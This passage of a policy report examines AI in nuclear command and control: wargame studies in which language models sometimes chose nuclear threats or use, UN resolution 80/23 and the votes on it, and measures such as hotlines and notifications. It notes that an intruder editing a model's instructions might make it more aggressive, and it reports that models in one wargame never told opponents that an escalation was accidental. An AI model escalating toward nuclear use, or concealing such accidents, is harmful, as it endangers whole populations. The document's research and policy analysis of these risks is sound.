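The best-supported concern is that models answer inconsistently. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same question about escalation agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore get very different advice. However, a more consistent model is not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

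The models' advice also depended on the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and models mentioned China's no-first-use policy in a quarter of the answers reviewed for China. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats or use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

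Simple precautions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 wargame with a small model. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, and the model took no nuclear actions in those runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This conclusion is too broad for their evidence, which comes from one model, one starting scenario and ten runs per setting. A lower score also does not necessarily mean better advice, because in some crises too little resistance could encourage an attacker.

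Their result also suggests a cyber risk that they did not test. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much more cautious, an intruder who can edit its instructions might be able to make it more aggressive.

None of these experiments measured what a human leader would do with the advice. A leader might reject a reckless suggestion, or accept it under pressure because of automation bias. Developers have replaced many of the tested models with newer ones, and a military system with its own instructions, documents and safeguards could behave differently from any of these models.

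### AI advice combined with corrupted information

None of the nuclear experiments described here compared AI advice based on accurate data with AI advice based on data an intruder had altered. They therefore did not test the combination of AI and cyber operations that most concerns UN expert bodies.

Payne's imminent-attack scenario comes closest to a false warning. It told each leader that intelligence agencies had high confidence that the opponent was about to launch, although the opponent had not yet made a move. The models' background briefing also mentioned "significant gaps" in the intelligence, which gave them a reason to doubt the warning. In one game, Claude questioned the report, reasoning that "acting on potentially flawed intelligence" could start the war it was trying to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions and eventually won. In another game,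 Gemini launched an all-out attack by turn 4, after its opponent had also escalated. Payne did not run the same scenario with a reliable report for comparison.

His simulation also included accidents, which raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps without the state's consent. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Only the affected side knew that the escalation was unintended, and no model told its opponent. Opponents tended to see the accidents as deliberate. This resembles the misreading that UN experts fear after a cyber incident, but the data in the game were accurate and only the intention was hidden.

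Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, did corrupt the information given to models, but in battlefield decisions based on 136 conflicts since 1945. In some runs they removed between 20% and 80% of the details, and in others they replaced the same shares with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. They report that this severely compromised the models' decisions. Three language models, all of which were also being tested, scored the decisions using checklists written by military law experts. The researchers inserted the false reports at random, whereas an intruder would choose the ones most likely to mislead.

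A direct test could extend the automation bias trials suggested earlier, in which some warning crews work with AI advice and others without it. Researchers would also vary whether the data was corrupted. The table uses invented figures to show the share of simulated false warnings that crews reported as attacks.

| | Accurate data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 2% | 10% |
| With AI advice | 1% | 25% |

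In this example, corrupted data raise the error rate by 8 percentage points without AI and by 24 points with it. The 16-point difference is the extra harm from combining AI with corrupted data. A trial that used only accurate data would have shown AI halving the number of errors.

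## Human control of nuclear weapons at the General Assembly and the NPT Review Conference

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for humans to keep control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including any that use AI. Resolution 80/23 passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, although three of them had already made their own commitments to human control. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could have made a shared commitment at the treaty's Review Conference in April and May 2026, but the conference ended without consensus.

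Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. Mexico wrote it and began consulting other governments in July 2025, the same month the Advisory Board published its own warning. When Mexico presented the draft on 30 October, its delegate stressed that the text created no new process and did not affect the budget, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

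### The risks and remedies in resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* opens with two main concerns. The first is that "artificial intelligence-driven decision-making" could weaken human control, distort the setting in which leaders decide and leave them less time to respond. The second is that the technical limits of AI systems could produce hallucinations (false output that looks plausible) or misleading results. The Assembly feared that either could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

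The resolution mentions hostile interference only in its passage on technical limits, which lists "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among the causes of flawed output. It does not use the words "cyber" or "ICT", but the phrase covers an intruder who corrupts warning software so that it reports a false attack. The resolution was supported by 118 governments, whereas the UN's cyber security groups had never agreed on a text linking AI, intrusion and nuclear use.

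The wording is awkward because the Assembly called these problems "inherent" in AI, but adversaries carry out intrusions, and they can also break into computers that use no AI. Switzerland voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on this paragraph. Its delegate said the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, and might imply that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)). The first criticism is fair, though AI does give intruders extra targets, such as training data. The second is weaker, because the Assembly's reference to misleading "outputs and understandings" allows for a person who believes the output and acts on it.

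In the same paragraph, the Assembly also wrongly described automation bias as a bias that affects training data and the design of algorithms. It occurs mainly in the people who use the finished software, so better training data would not eliminate it.

In the first of four operative paragraphs, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of NC3 until states eliminate nuclear weapons. In the second, it urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish doctrines stating that NC3 systems with AI will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to report voluntarily to relevant forums, "without prejudice to national security", on how they put this into practice. In the third, it stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and leaves existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings to develop them.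 In the fourth, it puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026.

The resolution is not binding, so "demands" carries only political weight. The call for doctrines is narrower than the demand. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon State" means a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which leaves out India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The resolution does not define the term, so those four could argue that the call was not addressed to them.

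The Assembly's remedy in these paragraphs is human control, which helps against an intruder only if the person in control can notice that the data are false. None of the paragraphs deals with intrusion itself, for example by asking states to keep out of each other's command systems or to secure their own.

### Who voted against the resolution

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Central African Republic joined them in voting against it in the Assembly a month later. India abstained, and China and Pakistan were not among the opponents.

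On the same day, the Assembly voted on two related texts, one on AI in the military domain and one on lethal autonomous weapons. The results come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
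| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (China abstained) |

The nuclear text received 49 fewer votes in favour than the one on military AI, and almost nine times as many countries abstained. The subject of AI alone does not explain this difference. France and the United Kingdom opposed the nuclear text but neither opposed nor abstained on the other two texts. Iran supported the nuclear text and abstained on the other two.

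### The reasons governments gave

Russia made the most detailed case against the resolution. Its delegate argued on 30 October that governments should discuss nuclear uses of AI as part of strategic stability, and mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. The delegate also called the draft premature, arguing that governments had no shared definition of AI or human control, so any declaration would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

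The complaint about definitions is sound, because governments that promise human control can mean very different things by it, but this does not mean they should wait. Russia said the draft prejudged international discussions on military AI, but then voted against the resolution that continued those discussions. Russia prefers talks among nuclear powers, but those were not going well either. In early November 2025 the United States told the committee that China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control.

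France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly explained their opposition in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). Their only stated reason was that the draft did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they restated their commitment to human control.

The resolution's paragraph on benefits mainly covers AI that helps with disarmament, for example by improving verification. It does not mention AI that could help a warning centre recognise a false alarm. The three governments' objection therefore has some merit, but it is a weak reason to vote against a text whose central demand they say they already meet. India and Japan raised similar concerns about balance but only abstained. The three governments may also have objected to the call to publish doctrines, but they did not say so.

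India's delegate said that humans would take any decision to use Indian nuclear weapons. India abstained because it considered the subject complex, saw no common understanding of the main concepts and thought AI could improve NC3. It also objected to stigmatising a whole technology. Japan praised Mexico's efforts and wanted to continue the discussion, but thought the text did not balance risks and opportunities correctly.

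Several supporters had doubts too. Australia, an American ally, said the resolution signalled a demand for human control and for openness about nuclear doctrine, but would have liked it to say more about the opportunities of AI. It encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-armed states, since those states have to manage the risks. Switzerland thought the text neglected what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons and left unclear how the follow-up work should proceed.

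Egypt, which wanted a stronger text, regretted that Mexico had made its proposal much less ambitious in order to win agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still rejected it. Switzerland welcomed the changes as a way to broaden support. Mexico's concessions probably won votes among states without nuclear weapons, but they did not persuade the nuclear-weapon states, which would have to carry out the demand.

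China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan gave no reasons in that debate. All four spoke on 30 October to explain their votes on other nuclear drafts, but none mentioned AI.

### How the national pledges differ

The Assembly took note of two existing pledges. On 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, the United Kingdom and the United States have a policy of maintaining "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. These three governments used almost the same words in a joint paper for the 2022 NPT Review Conference and repeated them after the vote in October 2025.

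These formulas cover different parts of the path from a sensor to a launch:

| Statement | Warning and assessment | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Sending and carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and United States, 2024 | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |
| France, United Kingdom and United States | Human control and involvement, if the action is "critical" | Human control and involvement | Human control and involvement, if the action is "critical" |
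| India, 2025 | Not mentioned | Humans decide | Not mentioned |
| Resolution 80/23 | Human control and oversight of NC3 systems | Human control and oversight | Human control and oversight of NC3 systems |

The difference matters most for warning and assessment. China could let software judge whether missiles were on their way, without any human check, and still keep the promise it made with the United States. France could not easily allow this under its own policy, because a warning of attack is critical to informing a decision.

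Each government decides which actions are critical. A French or British official might count the program that merges radar and satellite data as critical but leave out an intelligence tool that estimated a rival's intentions a week earlier. That estimate could still be why leaders believed a warning of attack.

The Assembly did not cite a pledge by Russia, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, lists uneven commitments, rivalry, and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons among the resolution's limits. The national pledges are all statements of policy, which a government can withdraw at any time.

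### What "human control and oversight" rules out

The wording clearly excludes a machine that detects an attack and launches a response without human involvement. The fully automated mode that the Soviet Perimeter system reportedly had would break every pledge in the table. This exclusion is useful even if no government currently plans such a system, because a country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has a motive to build one, and a public promise would make that harder to justify.

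But a government could weaken even this prohibition by moving the human decision earlier. Suppose a leader switches on an automatic retaliation system at the start of a crisis, set to launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the capital is lost. If the system launches two days later, the government could argue that the leader made the decision when switching it on, and that the system did not "autonomously initiate" anything. Critics would reply that nobody controlled the launch when it happened. Neither the Assembly's text nor the national pledges specify when a human has to be in control.

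The phrase could also exclude some safeguards. For example, a program that compares a launch order with direct sensor data and blocks the order if the sensors show no attack could prevent a catastrophe. But it would also take the final decision away from a human, and an intruder might use it to stop a legitimate order. A government could leave the final decision to a human by letting the software only delay an order or raise an alarm, with a person free to override it.

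The Assembly's demand is difficult to apply literally to whole systems. Many parts of NC3 encrypt, route or filter data far faster than any person could follow. Human control over these parts can only mean that people choose the rules, monitor the results and can intervene. Governments would have to decide how much intervention is enough, and the resolution sets no standard.

### What the words permit

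The phrase allows AI to do nearly everything except make the final choice. In the following hypothetical case, humans approve every important step:

1. AI software merges satellite and radar data and reports with 99% confidence that 40 missiles are approaching.
2. An officer has one minute to confirm the report. The officer's screen shows a map that the same software has drawn, and it looks convincing.
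3. A general passes the assessment to the president, who has about seven minutes.
4. Another program ranks three options, and the president chooses the one at the top.
5. Staff check the president's identity and send the order, and missile crews turn their keys.

The government could truthfully say that humans were in control throughout. A person confirmed the warning, the president made the decision and no machine initiated a launch. But nobody checked whether the missiles existed. If an intruder had corrupted the software, the president and the person who confirmed the warning would both have acted on the intruder's data.

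A useful test of control is whether the person would act differently if the software were wrong. The table compares two officers with the same formal authority. One sees only the software's summary, and the other can also see data straight from the sensors. All the figures are invented, including the assumption that 1 in 100 warnings is real.

| | Summary only | Summary and direct sensor data |
|---|---|---|
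| Real warnings that the officer approves | 98% | 97% |
| False warnings that the officer approves | 95% | 10% |
| False warnings that go to the president, out of 990 | About 940 | 99 |
| Chance that an approved warning is real | About 1% | About 9% |

The officer who sees only the summary approves almost every warning, so the president learns almost nothing from the approval. The chance that a warning is real is 1% before the review and about 1% after it. The officer with direct data stops nine out of ten false warnings and misses only slightly more real ones than the officer with the summary. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that requires a human to confirm each warning.

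Requiring more approvals does not necessarily stop more false warnings. If three officers each had a 50% chance of rejecting a false warning and used independent data, 12.5% (0.5³) of false warnings would get past all of them. If the second and third officers accepted the first officer's judgement, 50% would get through, even though three humans would still formally be in control.

Defenders of the pledges can answer that this weakness is older than AI. A president in 1980 also had only minutes, relied on assessments by others and could not inspect the radars. A ban on automatic launch need not solve every problem of nuclear command to be worth keeping. That is a good reason to keep the pledges, but not to rely on them as protection against a false warning. Officers in 1980 could check separate sensor data, and if AI replaces that data, human control becomes weaker even though the number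 of humans stays the same.

### What a published doctrine could add

The most useful word in the resolution may be "operationalizing". In the second paragraph, the Assembly asks nuclear-weapon states to put human control into practice as well as affirm it. A doctrine that did this would have to answer practical questions such as these:

- Can the officers who confirm a warning see data that no AI system has processed?
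- How long do they have, and what happens if they need more time?
- Can an officer who disagrees with the software stop the warning or attach an objection to it?
- Does the leader learn which parts of an assessment came from AI?

Such a rule has a precedent. After the false alarm of June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare most warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A modern version could require this comparison before an assessment reaches the president. Outsiders would learn much more from this rule than from a promise to keep "a human in the loop", and it would not reveal where the sensors are or how they work.

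Governments would still have reasons to keep some answers secret. If a rival knew that officers had 60 seconds to object, it could design a deception to last slightly longer. States could publish the principle and withhold the time limit. China is likely to resist more detailed disclosure. Speaking about another resolution during the October 2025 debate, its delegate argued that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that differences between countries' arsenals and security situations justify different levels of openness.

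Publishing the doctrine would give legislators, auditors and allies something specific to ask about, though it would not prove that the government followed it. An official's assurance that humans make the final decision gives a parliament little to test. If the published doctrine required officers to check the original sensor data, a parliamentary committee could ask in a closed session whether they had done so in the latest exercise.

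### The wider resolutions on military AI

Resolution 80/23 does not cover AI outside nuclear command, control and communications, such as conventional intelligence tools that can influence a nuclear decision. The Assembly's separate resolutions on AI in the military domain could cover such tools. The first, resolution 79/239 of December 2024, led to a report (A/80/78) with the Secretary-General's observations and conclusions on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, existing and proposed norms, and possible next steps.

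In December 2025, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva for states to discuss these conclusions. These produce no commitments, but they could help with the problem that Russia and India raised. States could work out what human control means for a targeting program or an intelligence tool, where the secrets are less sensitive, and later adapt the result to nuclear weapons.

Some of that work would not apply to nuclear weapons. A soldier supervising an armed drone may be able to abort an attack, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. A battlefield commander might also be able to send someone to check a target, whereas nuclear officers depend almost entirely on sensors and have only minutes to decide. A standard adequate for a drone could therefore be too weak for missile warning.

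In the resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which is further along, the Assembly called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to complete a set of elements for an instrument on such weapons, with a view to future negotiations. Such an instrument could affect AI in a weapon that selects its own targets, but it would not cover a program that advises a president, because that program is not a weapon.

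These texts have broader support than resolution 80/23, but Russia and the United States voted against both. Discussions in Geneva could therefore produce a definition that most countries accept but the two largest nuclear powers ignore.

### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

In resolution 80/23, the Assembly named meetings of treaty parties as one place to develop common understandings of human control. The most important such meeting in 2026 was the NPT Review Conference. The NPT commits the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to pursue negotiations on disarmament and its other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. The parties normally meet every five years to review how well the treaty is working and try to adopt a final document by consensus.

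The General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of nuclear-armed states, and in December 2025 it did so over those of four of the five that the NPT recognizes. At an NPT review conference, any one of the five can block a final document. A commitment there would therefore have been much harder to reach, but it would have had the consent of all five, and the parties could have asked at the next review what each of them had done to meet it.

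The positions taken in 2024 and 2025 suggest that the five nuclear-weapon states might have accepted a sentence limited to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all affirmed that control, so only Russia's agreement was missing. A sentence that also covered the information behind the decision would have gone beyond anything China had affirmed with the United States. Consensus therefore favours the narrowest wording, which leaves out warning and assessment. Agreement on these terms could have given governments a reason to consider the subject settled while the greater risk remained.

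States without nuclear weapons had prepared the ground with the Stockholm Initiative's working paper, but AI was a small part of a very contentious agenda. The First Committee's debates six months earlier show how far apart the parties were on older questions:

- **The Middle East:** Egypt and the Arab Group wanted stronger language on a zone free of nuclear weapons. Iran demanded that a text on nuclear threats also mention attacks on its nuclear facilities.
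- **The pace of disarmament:** Brazil, New Zealand and South Africa objected to wording that, in their view, attached conditions to the nuclear powers' duty to disarm.
- **Blame for the arms build-up:** The United States accused China of a rapid and opaque expansion and Russia of developing destabilising weapons. China replied to similar criticism that the states with the largest arsenals should make further cuts first.
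- **The ban treaty:** Austria wanted more recognition for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which France considers incompatible with the NPT.

Delegations requested 160 votes on the committee's proposals or parts of them that year. The committee can settle such disputes by majority vote, but an NPT conference has to find wording that nobody rejects. Even a paragraph on AI that everyone accepted would not be adopted if the parties could not agree on the rest of the document.

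The Review Conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, after those of 2015 and 2022. The five nuclear-weapon states therefore have no shared NPT commitment on AI. Their separate pledges remain in place but still differ, and the next conference has no agreed text to measure them against.

### The ban treaty's call in December 2026

The states that had already renounced nuclear weapons agreed more easily. The parties to the prohibition treaty held their first review conference in New York in early December 2026. Mexico had written resolution 80/23, and Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at the country's UN mission, spoke about the risks of AI in nuclear weapon systems at the 2026 Nuclear Ban Forum.

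At the end of the conference, the treaty's 75 parties called for human control of nuclear weapons. Their call largely repeats the General Assembly's demand, and fewer states back it. It is useful because it keeps up the pressure in a year when the NPT parties could not agree.

Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced nuclear powers despite their boycott. She pointed to a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and to a French law that expanded compensation for victims of nuclear explosions (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). She said both governments knew this was a key issue for the conference. Her examples concern harm from past tests, which a government can acknowledge without changing how it commands its weapons.

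## The Advisory Board's 2026 work on transparency, crisis communication and preventive diplomacy

While the NPT Review Conference was heading for failure in the spring of 2026, the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters was studying measures that governments can take without a treaty. Its interim report, published in July 2026 as document A/81/257, covers transparency and confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and exchanges of information, which lower the chance that states misread each other. The Board judged that hostile rhetoric, rivalry and brinkmanship had raised the risk of miscalculation "to a degree not seen since the Cold War". Its final recommendations are due in June 2027, so the interim report contains priorities and ideas but few firm proposals.

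### The Board's mandate and first findings

The Secretary-General asked the Board to spend 2026 and 2027 on how transparency, crisis communication and preventive diplomacy could rebuild trust. Members are to review existing measures, identify gaps, and suggest adaptations or new measures. Venkatesh Varma, who had earlier urged the Board to study how technologies interact, chaired its meetings in Geneva in January and New York in June. According to UNODA, the 2026 members include people from six nuclear-armed states: China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

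The judgement about miscalculation is expert opinion. The Board did not measure the risk or compare particular crises from the two periods. The world has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, so the claim must depend on how governments behave and communicate. The Board's case is stronger on that point, since New START expired between its two sessions. However, none of the outside experts who briefed the members came from a military command.

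The Board chose five areas for its remaining work:

- Reaffirm international law as the basis of peace and security.
- Avoid escalation, especially nuclear escalation, through restraint and better communication.
- Restore trust between states through dialogue and diplomacy.
- Limit harm to civilians, including by protecting critical infrastructure.
- Keep the UN at the centre of this work and use its technical expertise to help states.

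The Board's 2025 recommendations did not mention nuclear weapons, but in 2026 it said that its lessons applied most urgently to them and that preserving existing nuclear measures was the minimum.

The Board also found that states tend to stop taking part in measures that stand alone, such as the UN's reports on military spending, where participation has fluctuated, while measures tied to a treaty weaken when the treaty ends. It did not say how to avoid both problems.

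### Building confidence without trust

The Board distinguished measures that build trust from those that build confidence. Trust often takes sustained political effort, while confidence is possible even when states trust each other very little. For example, if a government receives notice of a rival's missile test and the test takes place on the announced day, it can rely on the next notice without believing that the rival means well. The Board also distinguished formal agreements from informal practical arrangements, which it thought might be easier to achieve at present.

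This makes confidence the more realistic aim for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Rivals are unlikely to believe each other's general assurances about secret software, but they might come to rely on the kind of message that has proved accurate before.

The Board proposed to develop three approaches to nuclear risk: greater transparency, crisis communication and preventive diplomacy. Members warned that transparency alone no longer reassures people when disinformation can distort what they see. The proposal on crisis communication included more lines that would keep working in a crisis.

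The third approach deals with the human factor and links between practitioners and decision-makers. The Board gave no details, but said human decision-making was particularly important because AI and nuclear weapons might be combined. One useful link would be between the officers who run a warning system and the leader who would act on its output. If they met before a crisis, the leader could learn what a "high confidence" rating means and which kinds of error the software has made in exercises. Officers from rival states could also meet to learn how each side handles a doubtful alarm.

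### Possible tools for military AI

Researchers proposed confidence-building measures for military AI before the Board's work. CNAS (2021), a research institute in Washington, suggested that such measures could create standards for sharing information and notifying others about AI-enabled systems. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, presented them as a way forward while global talks on military AI were deadlocked.

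The Board listed several tools that it might develop. The table applies five of them to missile warning, which the Board did not do.

| Tool | Possible use in missile warning | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary declaration | A state announces that AI merges its radar and satellite data, and that officers can see the original readings | Other states cannot check this |
| Incident notification | A state tells its rival that its warning system has malfunctioned | The message reveals a weakness |
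| Shared terms | Both sides agree on the difference between a malfunction, an intrusion and an attack | Terms do not establish which one has occurred |
| Common testing standards | Each side tests in the same way whether its software detects corrupted data | The results would probably stay secret |
| Structured dialogue | Officers discuss how each side would respond to a false alarm | Governments may suspend the talks when relations worsen |

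The Board left open whether the measures should address safety, security or both, whom they should apply to, and what they should prevent. The choice between safety and security matters for NC3 because engineers may need hours or days to tell a fault in warning software, which is a safety problem, from an intrusion, which is a security problem. A government would most need an arrangement while the cause was still unknown, and one that covered only safety or only security would be hardest to use then.

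UNIDIR has studied in more detail what states might accept. At a workshop in late May 2024, it asked delegates from all the UN's regional groups to score ten kinds of measure from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for likely impact. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) reports the average scores, some of which appear below.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
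|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Create an international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a group of governmental experts on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates expected principles for high-risk uses to have the most impact, but found a national strategy easiest to accept, since it requires little of a government. Military talks scored well on both impact and acceptability, perhaps because they require no commitment beyond talking. New institutions scored worst, and some delegates worried that they would duplicate other work. The low score is a practical problem because some emerging technologies still have no dedicated forum in the UN's disarmament system,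 as UNODA (2026) noted in April.

These scores are weak evidence of what nuclear-armed states would do. The workshop was closed, and Puscas warned that a larger group might have answered differently. Eighteen months later, six nuclear-armed states voted against the General Assembly's resolution on AI in NC3. The survey also left out hotlines and incident notifications, although participants suggested reporting incidents or signalling when a system behaved unexpectedly. Puscas later briefed the Advisory Board on this research, so the similarity between the two lists of tools is not independent confirmation.

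Some delegates thought the lack of an agreed definition of AI would delay progress. Others replied that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon was. The reply is convincing for incident notifications, because two governments can agree to report any false missile warning, whatever kind of software produced it.

### A false warning, hour by hour

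In this hypothetical example, Norland and Sutland are nuclear-armed rivals in a political crisis. Norland's warning centre uses AI to merge satellite and radar data. One night, the software reports six missiles from Sutland.

| Time | Events | What the measures could change |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | Officers find no missiles in the direct sensor data and reject the warning, but bomber crews have already started their engines | Almost nothing: Norland's officers have to catch the error themselves |
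| Hour 1 | Engineers find altered files and suspect an intrusion. Sutland notices the bombers | **Notification:** Norland reports a malfunction and explains that the bombers are a precaution |
| Hour 3 | Norland relies on older software. Its ministers suspect Sutland | **Hotline:** The leaders question each other and agree not to move more forces |
| Hour 8 | Norland drafts a statement about a "cyber attack", which Sutland could read as an accusation of an act of war | **Agreed vocabulary:** The statement says "suspected intrusion, cause unknown" |
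| Hour 24 | Engineers trace the altered files to a supplier's faulty update | **Notification:** Norland reports the cause, and both sides stand down |

The notification in hour 1 is useful because Sutland can see the bombers but not the fault that set them in motion. Suppose Sutland's leaders think there is a 10% chance that Norland is preparing an attack. Suppose too that a state with a genuine fault would send a notification 90% of the time, and that a state planning an attack would send a false one 30% of the time. Once a notification arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

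0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 4%.

But if no notification arrives, it rises to

0.1 × 0.7 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 44%.

Silence is therefore more alarming when governments routinely send notifications. This could be dangerous if Norland stayed silent only because its lawyers were still arguing over the text, or because an intruder had cut the line. And if attackers were as likely to send false notifications as honest governments were to send true ones, Sutland would learn nothing from the message and the chance would stay at 10%.

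A hotline lets leaders ask questions that a written notice doesn't answer. Sutland's leader could ask why the bombers were still on alert, and Norland's could ask whether Sutland had recently entered its networks. But Sutland's leader may not know about every operation by Sutland's intelligence services, and Norland has no quick way to check a denial. The line could also fail if it used the same satellites or networks as the damaged system. An intruder might use AI to imitate a leader's voice, so both sides would need a way to confirm who was speaking.

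The agreed vocabulary keeps Norland from accusing Sutland of more than the evidence supports. Its main weakness is that officials can use the right term for what they believe and still be wrong about the cause. In hour 8, "suspected intrusion" accurately describes what the engineers think, but the real cause is a faulty update. Some events also don't fit the categories well. If someone corrupted the software's training data two years earlier, officials might disagree about whether the false warning was a malfunction or an attack.

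The measures depend on each other. The notification in hour 1 could start the quarrel it was meant to prevent if there were no shared vocabulary, and Sutland would need a hotline to ask what the notification meant. None of the measures replaces the officers' check in the first ten minutes.

### What hotlines and notifications have achieved

The United States proposed rapid links between major capitals in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for them, according to the Atomic Archive's page *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Washington and Moscow agreed on a line the following year. It carried telegraph messages instead of telephone calls, which are easier to mishear. According to Puscas, they used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The line therefore helped leaders communicate during wars between other countries, which is a different task from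 settling a warning of attack within minutes.

The notification in the Norland example has a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording is broad enough to cover a cyber operation against warning software, and the two countries could confirm this reading without negotiating a new treaty. But the agreement did not prevent a dispute over the false alarm of November 1979, which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained about in a letter to President Carter.

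Notifications of missile tests have become routine. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, now Russia, requires each side to announce launches of long-range missiles at least a day ahead, with the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead will land. Special centres in the two capitals exchange these messages but do not manage crises. The Advisory Board counted launch notifications and crisis lines among the arrangements that still reduce the risk of miscalculation.

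These notices work well partly because they give away few secrets, since the other side would probably see the launch anyway, and because its own sensors soon confirm whether the notice was accurate. A notice about a software fault has neither advantage. Sutland could not see the fault in Norland's computers, and it might not have known that Norland's warning system was impaired until Norland told it.

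Even a correct notice can fail to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about the launch of a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the message did not reach the crews of Russia's warning radars, and the rocket caused an alarm. An AI incident channel that ended in a foreign ministry would have the same weakness unless officials there could contact the warning centre at once.

### The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan

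The Board cited the *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, signed on 31 December 1988, as an example of a measure suited to its region. Each country promises not to take, encourage or join in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. On 1 January each year, they exchange the latitude and longitude of these sites.

The agreement between India and Pakistan arose from fears on both sides. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 made Pakistan worry that its own facilities would be next, and India worried about Pakistan's new American fighter aircraft. In December 1985, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and officials then turned the promise into a written agreement. According to *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024), Pakistan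 wanted a clause on regular contact, but India feared that it would lead to inspections. Pakistan gave way, so the agreement has no verification and no body to settle disputes.

Critics have argued that the lists could help an attacker choose targets. Mehmood replies that the two countries keep the listed locations imprecise. The only public lists, from 1999, give coordinates without seconds. Because the midpoint of each site is also uncertain, the coordinates only place a site within a circle with a radius of 3 to 6 kilometres. At the upper end, the circle covers about 113 square kilometres, or three-quarters of the area of Washington, DC. For some sensitive sites, the lists give the coordinates of a nearby town. Each government also decides which sites to list.

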